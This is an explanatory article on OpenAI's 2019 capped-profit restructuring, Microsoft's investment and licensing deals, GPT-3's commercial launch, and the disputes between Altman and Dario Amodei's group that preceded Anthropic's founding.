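# OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit restructuring, the Microsoft deal and the strain with its safety researchers

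## OpenAI before the restructuring, and the people involved

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its chatbot, ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 its leaders set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to a language model, GPT-3. At the end of that year Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

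People often say that commercial pressure drove the safety researchers to leave OpenAI. Judging that explanation requires knowing what OpenAI had promised before the money came, why it wanted the money, and what those researchers worked on.

### The nonprofit

The founders deliberately made OpenAI a nonprofit, which has no shareholders expecting a return. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the founding announcement, gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders argued that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, and that when it did, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They also encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors, including Elon Musk,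 Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the next few years.

Musk had doubts about the structure even before the launch. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this email and others in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk over its move away from the nonprofit form. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so they are good evidence of what people wrote at the time but may leave out part of the story.

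### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

In the spring of 2018, OpenAI published the Charter, a short statement of its principles. It gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so safely. It said its main duty was to humanity, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that might get in the way of broad benefit. A year before the restructuring, OpenAI's leadership already expected to need "substantial resources".

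The best-known passage is the merge-and-assist clause. In it, OpenAI worries that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI" before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the specifics case by case, but it gave as a typical trigger that the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

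The clause matters to people who fear a race because it could ease the pressure to rush. If two laboratories each believe the other is a few months from AGI, both have a reason to cut safety testing short, even if they would prefer to go slowly, because every month of testing raises the chance that the rival finishes first. If one of them can credibly promise to drop out and help, the other can take its time. The clause also matters commercially, because OpenAI would have to stop competing just when its own technology was worth the most.

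It is unclear how much the promise bound OpenAI, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and no outside body could enforce the clause. Estimating whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years is also guesswork. In the same Charter, OpenAI argued that safety and policy advocacy alone would be insufficient, so it also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which would require funding.

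The word "merge" comes from *OpenAI LP*, the announcement of the new company, and is not in the Charter. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors then received less or nothing. The leadership still pointed to the clause as a safeguard in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside.

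### Why money became urgent

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, still thought of AI mainly as a problem of ideas. He wrote to Musk that large clusters of computers were well worth having, but that talented people mattered more. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In between, OpenAI had begun training software to play the video game Dota 2 and found that the software got better as the team added computers. A single experiment on the simple one-against-one version of the game already took more than a thousand processor cores.

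In July 2017 Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips on which researchers train neural networks. He put the cost at no more than $12 million for equipment, plus $5–6 million to run it over the next year. OpenAI could afford that, but he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially. He thought AGI would take something under $10 billion in hardware, an upper limit ten times what donors had pledged. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing power used in the field's largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, or 300,000-fold in all.

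Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote in a July 2017 message that Musk had just told him a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed. The three then fell out over control. Musk wanted more than half of the equity, the post of chief executive and initial control of the company. In a September 20 email, Sutskever and Brockman objected that this gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their own decisions. Musk broke off the talks within minutes. The email shows that OpenAI's commercial temptations predate the Microsoft deal by almost two years.

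On February 20, 2018, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI supporters* (OpenAI, 2018) that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise, citing a possible future conflict with Tesla's own work on AI. Three weeks earlier, Musk had written privately that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 article republished by To Vima, describe Musk as OpenAI's principal financial supporter in 2017, so his exit worsened an existing funding problem.

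Donations looked unlikely to fill the gap. In January 2018 Brockman emailed Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. In the same email, he listed trying to remain a nonprofit as part of keeping the moral high ground.

In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough cash for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk answered later that month that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The urgency came from the scale at which OpenAI's leaders wanted to compete.

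### Language models, APIs and limited partnerships

Much of the money ended up going into language models, which are programs that predict text. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It writes by picking one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To train it, researchers run it over enormous amounts of human writing and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could also translate, summarize and answer questions to some degree, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

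In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's performance changes as it grows. They used the loss $L$, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss fell as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. For computing power $C$, the relation is $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, with a small constant $\alpha$, provided that the model is large enough and there is enough text. Each tenfold increase in $C$ therefore multiplies the loss by $10^{-\alpha}$. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. This mattered for a laboratory's budget because researchers could forecast how much a larger computer would reduce the loss.

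OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which is a connection between programs. A developer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets the model's output back. The developer pays for the output, and the model stays with OpenAI.

A limited partnership has two kinds of partner. The general partner runs the business. The limited partners put in money and share in the profits but do not manage the business, and they can normally lose no more than they put in. At OpenAI LP, the nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners.

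### The people

Sam Altman co-chaired the nonprofit with Musk from 2015 and was chief executive by March 2019. Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer from the start and also chaired the board by March 2019. Sutskever went from research director to chief scientist. All three sat on the nonprofit's board.

Dario Amodei trained as a biophysicist and, according to his website, worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, before OpenAI. Brockman had tried to recruit him for the founding team but failed. Amodei joined in mid-2016, Hagey and Jin write in To Vima, and rose to research director. In 2019 he asked for the title of vice president of research, and in November Altman emailed the board that he had agreed. By the time Amodei left, he and Sutskever were jointly setting the direction of research, according to *Organizational update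 from OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2020), which announced his departure.

His sister Daniela Amodei became friends with Brockman when they both worked at Stripe, and Brockman later recruited her to OpenAI. She worked on engineering management and recruiting, and led the language project with Alec Radford, whose research laid the groundwork for the GPT models. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who joined in 2016, ran policy.

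Holden Karnofsky, who was never on OpenAI's staff, was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky got a seat on the board to oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other member. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario, who was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky and Daniela married, and she joined OpenAI the year after. From then on, his wife and brother-in-law were both managers under the board on which he helped oversee safety. These ties don't discredit their views on safety, but they make it hard to separate professional from personal loyalties.

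Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, but it would not have been surprised if new ones arose.

### Safety researchers who built the large models

In March 2019 OpenAI LP had around 100 employees working on capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy. Dario and Daniela Amodei and the colleagues close to them worked across all three areas. Dario Amodei co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Work on this method is safety research, and it also makes models more useful to paying customers.

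Both Amodeis and Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement, in which OpenAI held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. GPT-3 followed fifteen months later with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Dario Amodei designed and led that research. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the scaling-law study with his guidance, used its results to decide how large to make the model. Clark led the analysis of its social effects. Kaplan, McCandlish and Clark later helped found Anthropic.

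"Safety team" is therefore a loose label for the people who left. They built the largest model OpenAI had, so they are unlikely to have objected to large models as such. If they left because of commercial pressures, they must have disagreed with what OpenAI did with the models and who got to decide.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2020

- **February 20, 2018:** OpenAI announces that Musk is leaving the board.
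- **Spring 2018:** OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- **February 14, 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- **March 11, 2019:** OpenAI announces OpenAI LP.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- **November 2019:** Altman tells the board that Dario Amodei will be vice president of research.
- **January 2020:** Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues publish the scaling laws.
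- **May 2020:** OpenAI introduces GPT-3.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI launches the API, its first commercial product.
- **December 29, 2020:** OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei is leaving to start a new project with a handful of colleagues.

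## What the company's documents of 2019 and 2020 show

By the end of 2018, OpenAI's leaders wanted billions of dollars and doubted that donors would supply them. According to GeekWire's report from the courtroom, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified in 2026 that he learned over dinner with Altman in 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new "capped profit" company. Scott said he had never seen that structure before. OpenAI announced the new structure on March 11, 2019.

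### How OpenAI LP worked

Most of the staff moved to the new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company's primary fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit) was to advance the aims of the Charter. Directors of an ordinary company owe that duty to the company and its shareholders. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result.

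Only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts. If the board had to decide whether to stop competing and help a rival under the merge-and-assist clause, the directors who stood to lose money would have had to abstain.

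The board had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Three of them (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. OpenAI did not announce which directors held stakes, or how the limit applied to relatives and foundations. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board, and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. Karnofsky's wife worked at the company, which was offering its staff equity. OpenAI also reserved the right to change the structure "as the world changes", and it named no outside body to enforce the rules.

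### A cap of 100 times

First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. If an investor puts in $I$, the agreed multiple is $m$ and the stake earns $R$ in total, then the investor receives $\min(R, mI)$ and the nonprofit receives $\max(0, R - mI)$. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch used the example of a $10 million investment, which would have to earn $1 billion before the cap took effect. Its reporter thought a multiple of 10 or 20 might have served just as well. For that $10 million, the two ends of the range work out like this:

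| The stake earns | Investor keeps (100× cap) | Nonprofit gets (100× cap) | Nonprofit gets (10× cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing | nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing | $400 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $900 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $9.9 billion |

Critics complained that the structure was limited in name only. Until a stake has earned 100 times its cost, its owner keeps every dollar and so has the same reason as an ordinary shareholder to want more profit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expressed a similar view in an email of July 14, 2019. She wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The email became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, and GeekWire published it in January 2026.

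OpenAI replied that the high multiple matched the risk, that later investors would get lower multiples, and that AGI would be worth orders of magnitude more than the company could ever owe its investors. If AGI were worth that much, even a very generous cap would leave most of the money to the nonprofit. But this depends on OpenAI building AGI and earning a large share of its value. If OpenAI had only become a very successful software company, its first investors could have taken their full share of the profits without reaching the cap.

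People's views of the restructuring therefore tended to follow their views of AGI. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan described the argument in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post he wrote the day after the announcement and published more widely in 2020. By his account, supporters mostly thought AGI was a serious possibility in the near term, and they believed a laboratory without billions of dollars would have no influence over how it arrived. Critics felt betrayed, and many of them did not believe that OpenAI meant what it said about AGI. Irpan, who then put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10%, cautiously accepted the change. But he reported that the announcement had left open what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap to 1,000 times.

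Jack Clark, who left with the Amodeis less than two years later and co-founded Anthropic, publicly defended OpenAI LP when reporters asked about the restructuring. He told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been talking to everyone involved for more than a year and that the new arrangement was not much of a shift internally. Clark was speaking for his employer, so this is weak evidence of what he privately thought.

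### Microsoft's billion

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment on July 22, 2019. In its press release, Microsoft (2019) listed three terms. The companies would jointly build supercomputers for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI would move its services to Azure. Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new AI technologies.

In a post the same day, OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider. It also described the commercial side of the deal as licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", a limit that Microsoft's press release did not include. The limit was important to OpenAI because it suggested that Microsoft could make money from technologies developed before AGI, while AGI itself stayed outside the deal.

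The limit was only as clear as the definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by economically valuable work. Brockman's July post described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system might meet one of these tests years before the other. Neither company announced who would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI.

In a June 2019 memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the investment, Scott warned that Google had used its own computing infrastructure to pull ahead in AI. Microsoft needed a customer whose demands would show it what to build. Hood expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing, which the cap did not cover, than from its capped return.

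Kahn (2019) wrote in the Fortune article *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. Kahn also quoted Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, who called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project" and wondered why Microsoft needed it when the company already had its own respected research institution.

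Brockman told Kahn by email that he saw no contradiction between the deal and OpenAI's founding ideals, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said OpenAI would refuse to license something if doing so went against its mission, but also that the point of licensing was to pay for building AGI. A laboratory that needs billions of dollars may find it very hard to turn down its main source of income, even if it has the right to.

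Brockman described Microsoft's stake as "significant but not majority". Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used. OpenAI told Fortune that Microsoft was not part of the first round, which had a cap of 100 times the investment, but declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. According to testimony at the 2026 trial, reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft was aiming in early 2023 for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion of investments. That is about seven times the money, which fits OpenAI's statement that later investors would get lower multiples, but it is only a hint of the cap because the figure was a target covering several investments. GeekWire, reporting on the same testimony, mentioned a footnote that provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double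 the return in four years.

The announcements also left out how much power Microsoft had acquired. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, included in the court exhibits, Microsoft would get approval rights over "Major Decisions". These covered changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed the consent of limited partners who had together contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could effectively veto them. Brockman's description of Microsoft's stake could still have been accurate, because a partner's share of the contributions can differ from its share of the ownership.

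The veto over mergers is directly relevant to the merge-and-assist clause, but the 2019 announcements did not mention it. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. Journalists later reported a dispute inside OpenAI over Microsoft's terms. The exhibits also have gaps, since Musk's lawyers selected them to support his case. The trial did not settle whether the restructuring was proper, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

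### GPT-3 becomes a product

Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. GPT-3 was the largest project of the research group that Dario Amodei led, so the group depended on computers that the Microsoft deal paid for, whatever its members thought of the terms.

The research paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* came out in May 2020. The researchers trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. "Few-shot" means that a user can get the model to do a new task by including a few examples in the text it receives, without further training. This made GPT-3 easier to sell. Earlier systems generally needed separate engineering for each task, but OpenAI could offer the same model to a search company and to a maker of study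 aids.

OpenAI launched the API on June 11, 2020. In Fortune's *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, Vanian (2020) called the launch the lab's "first step into the corporate world." Early customers included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave two reasons for selling a product. The income would help fund its mission, and working with customers would teach it how to deploy powerful AI safely. It gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it. The first was that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organizations except bigger companies could have used them anyway. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

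The last reason was the same worry that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2 a year earlier. Both safety and revenue were now reasons to keep the model on OpenAI's own computers. A researcher afraid of automated propaganda and a manager who needed income could both fully support the API. They were more likely to disagree about how quickly to admit customers and which uses to refuse, since every refusal cost the company money.

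OpenAI was cautious when it first opened its API, offering it only as a private test and vetting each user individually. It promised to end access for uses that caused physical or mental harm, such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). These rules appear in a July copy of the announcement, *OpenAI API* (2020). The version now on OpenAI's website includes answers that the company revised on September 18, 2020.

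By September the rules were more detailed. Developers had to pass a review before their applications could go live. OpenAI asked them how risky the application was, who would use it and how they planned to deal with misuse. It was especially wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, and it suggested safeguards such as having a person check the output. These written rules are some evidence that OpenAI was still concerned about misuse once it had something to sell, but they don't show how often it turned a paying customer away.

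On September 22 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Microsoft (2020) announced in its headline that it would "exclusively license" the model. OpenAI (2020) left the word "exclusive" out of its own announcement and assured developers that they could keep using the API as before. The two accounts are compatible because other companies could send text to GPT-3 and build on the answers, while only Microsoft had a license to use the underlying technology in its own products.

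In fourteen months, Microsoft went from preferred partner to exclusive licensee of OpenAI's most powerful model. Musk tweeted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. At a meeting that October, Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, according to notes in the court record.

### How OpenAI's stated plans changed

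Brockman signed all three announcements in which OpenAI explained how it would make money. In March 2019 he and Sutskever wrote that it was best for now to work only on new technology, "not commercial products". They hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. In July 2019 Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would license technology instead. When OpenAI launched its API as a product in June 2020, Brockman and his co-authors wrote that it had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology".

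OpenAI did not break a formal promise, because the March statement began with the word "today" and the same passage mentioned flexibility about future returns. But the plan changed a great deal in fifteen months, and by the standard Brockman set in July 2019, launching a product meant a change of focus. This is the strongest support in OpenAI's own documents for the view that commercial needs were reshaping the laboratory while the Amodei group worked there.

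The documents cannot show how staff felt about the restructuring, because company announcements present a single position and usually leave out employees' objections. In March 2019, Irpan noticed that the current and former employees tweeting about OpenAI LP cautiously supported it, but he warned that people with other opinions might be keeping quiet. The API launch and the exclusive license came a few months before the departures, but other events at OpenAI in 2020 also preceded them, and the timing alone does not establish a cause.

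### The end of the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap that Irpan had worried it might raise. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and can now give investors unlimited returns, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. It now owns 26% of the company, in place of its claim to everything above the cap. Microsoft (2025) reported a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and an extension of its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, making Microsoft's license non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed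 total, whether or not it reaches AGI. The rate stays at 20%, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026).

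## What journalists later reconstructed

Journalists have interviewed the people involved, most of them anonymously, to find out how OpenAI's staff felt about the restructuring and the Microsoft deal.

Karen Hao published the first reconstruction, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. After three days at OpenAI's office, she concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded its founding ideals of openness and collaboration. None of the people she interviewed had Anthropic to defend, because the article appeared ten months before the Amodei group left. Complaints about commercial pressure therefore predate Anthropic, which now benefits from them.

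The later accounts appeared after Anthropic had become a serious competitor. Hao returned to the subject in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders for a Wall Street Journal article in March 2026, which To Vima republished. In August the technology news site The Information profiled Dario Amodei, and the Chinese portal Ifeng published a translation, *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

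Kevin Roose's article on the split appeared in The Atlantic in late September 2026. He had interviewed more than 150 people and obtained unpublished emails and chat logs for *The AGI Chronicles*, his book about the race to build superintelligence. He discussed the book in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026). Two Chinese outlets retold the article at length, Wallstreetcn in Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！* (2026) and QbitAI in *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). They disagree on some details.

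When several of these journalists tell the same story, it is weaker confirmation than it looks, because most of these events had only a few witnesses, some of whom have probably talked to more than one reporter. Many of the people who know the Amodei group's side best now work at Anthropic, which gains from a reputation as the safer company. Hagey and Jin write that Anthropic's staff describe its brand strategy as being the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. People at OpenAI have the opposite interest, and some of them told Roose that the Amodeis wanted power and presented it as virtue. Emails that participants wrote at the time are better evidence than either side's memories.

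### The layoffs and the plan to raise money from governments

The quarrels began before OpenAI had a product. In 2017 its Universe project, which tried to train AI to play games and use computers as people do, was going badly. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including one person who later co-founded Anthropic. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei was horrified and thought the firings needlessly cruel.

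That fall, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave the leadership a presentation. The adviser suggested that OpenAI could coordinate between AI companies, and eventually between them and the US government, as a step toward international coordination on advanced AI. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid destabilizing the world order. That group includes Russia and China. Amodei thought selling AGI to them was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

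Five people told Roose about what insiders called the "Countries Plan." In Long's retelling, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to auction the rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments, including the US government. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI out of private hands for national security reasons, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. According to QbitAI, the plan began as an international consortium that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, then became a contest in which countries would pay for priority access.

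An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. If QbitAI's version is right, the two sides may be describing different stages of the same discussions, or they may disagree about whether paying for priority access counts as a sale.

The best evidence that the plan went beyond a collaboration is an email that Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. He warned that the plan would make an arms race worse, could lead to human rights abuses and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The email shows how Amodei understood the plan at the time, but the people who proposed it may have seen it differently.

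The accounts also disagree about how long the plan lasted. Hagey and Jin write that people at OpenAI discussed it briefly. Long writes that OpenAI shelved it because Microsoft came in, which would mean Microsoft's money replaced a source of funding Amodei found far worse.

The Information reported that in 2018 Amodei proposed a rule that OpenAI's for-profit arm sell access to AGI only to companies and governments that respected democratic and human rights norms. Other managers replied that OpenAI was in no position to judge who met that standard, and the proposal failed. The proposal suggests that Amodei did not object to every kind of sale.

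### Power, credit and Greg Brockman

Hagey and Jin focus mostly on quarrels over power and credit, and the article as To Vima republished it does not mention Microsoft. When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised they would not be. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman could have kept both promises, since people can have the power to fire a chief executive without running the company, but Amodei saw them as conflicting. His distrust of Altman therefore began more than a year before the Microsoft deal.

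The next fight began when Brockman wanted to work on language models and Dario Amodei refused. Altman lobbied Dario to let him join. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons to keep Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified at being drawn into a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman eventually backed down.

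Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, since Amodei thought he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in November 2019, he promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman also told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

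OpenAI had no outside customers when most of this happened, so commercialization cannot explain it. But according to *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal article, Hagey also finds plenty of evidence for the usual explanation, that the group left over safety.

The Information reported that, starting in 2018, Amodei pressed OpenAI to check its papers for information hazards, meaning findings that are dangerous for people to know. He worried that other countries would hack OpenAI and steal its research, so he often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. OpenAI's employees were used to sharing their code and discussions across the company, but two people told The Information that Amodei's safety team, and later the team that built GPT-3, kept much of theirs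 private. This would have protected the research from theft, but it also gave Amodei's teams more control over OpenAI's most important work, and colleagues on other teams resented it.

### What Altman promised Microsoft

The Microsoft deal turned this distrust of Altman into a dispute about safety. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that the Amodei group was stunned to learn how much Altman had promised Microsoft, and feared these commitments would make it hard to hold back a model that turned out to be unsafe. In the chapter "Gods and Demons", Hao writes that Amodei thought Altman habitually told people what they wanted to hear to get their agreement, and that they discovered too late that he had misled them. Amodei considered this dangerous as well as dishonest, because he believed Altman might one day control a technology that could devastate civilization.

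Roose reports that Amodei wanted to protect the merge-and-assist clause during the negotiations with Microsoft. A safer project would most likely join forces with OpenAI by acquiring it, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no right to block an acquisition.

The two retellings of Roose's article differ over what happened next. According to Long, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either given in to close the deal or never raised the matter, and had then lied to him. According to QbitAI, Altman agreed to take care of it, failed to get it into the contract and left Amodei with the impression that he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

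This difference affects how serious the charge is. In Long's version, Amodei knew he had not got the guarantee, and the dispute is over why. In QbitAI's version, Altman misled him about whether Microsoft had even heard the request. In either case, the charge rests on a private exchange between two men who now run competing companies.

The terms themselves are much better documented. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, made public in Musk's lawsuit, the deal gave Microsoft an effective veto over mergers. So Amodei had good reason to worry, whatever Altman told him. Microsoft could have blocked a merger, which Amodei thought was the most likely way for OpenAI to keep the Charter's promise. OpenAI might still have kept it in another way, for example by ending its own AGI project and lending its researchers to a rival.

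A former OpenAI executive told The Information that in 2019 the company's safety researchers delayed Microsoft's investment by several months because they feared that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not finished training, might already be AGI. The delay irritated colleagues who wanted the commercial business to move faster, and the executive compared the safety team to a priesthood.

The dates make part of this story doubtful. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that it and Microsoft built after the investment, so before July 2019 the researchers could only have worried about a planned or early version of the model. The story also comes from one unnamed person who plainly disliked the safety team. But the fear would have made some sense, because the deal was meant to cover only pre-AGI technologies. If the executive is right about the delay, Amodei's group had enough influence in 2019 to delay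 a billion-dollar investment.

### Who could use GPT-3

Amodei led the work on GPT-3 but objected to how OpenAI released it. Hao explains in *Gods and Demons* that Amodei favored developing AI quickly while limiting how fast people adopted it. On this view, a lab should build the most capable models it can, study them, and be slow to let others use them.

During the API's private test in 2020, Amodei asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had come across a second, longer list that Altman had never mentioned. QbitAI writes that Amodei suspected the leadership of bypassing the review process to speed up the commercial launch.

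This is the most directly commercial charge, and it is hard to assess. If Altman knowingly sent a partial list, he was hiding customers from the executive whose team had built the model. But a list of approved customers grows during a test, and two departments may keep different versions. Neither retelling gives the number of extra names or Altman's explanation, or describes any harm the extra customers caused.

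Also in 2020, Altman met the rapper Kanye West and offered him early access to GPT-3. West had recently posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award. Jack Clark, who ran policy, objected and stopped the plan. The episode made headlines, including IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026), when Roose's article came out. To people who wanted a careful launch, it reflects poorly on Altman's judgment. It also shows that in 2020 the policy team could still overrule the chief executive on who got access.

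### The breakdown of 2020

Amodei was thinking about leaving well before the API launch. QbitAI reports that in 2019 he emailed colleagues to say that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it later. The email is the clearest sign in any of the accounts that commercialization itself worried him, because he wrote it before he had a competing company to promote. However, he was making a prediction and did not identify a safety measure that OpenAI had already given up for money.

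He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Jared Kaplan suggested that they start their own company instead and take the people who cared about safety with them. The API and the exclusive license to Microsoft may have confirmed their decision, but cannot have been the source of the idea.

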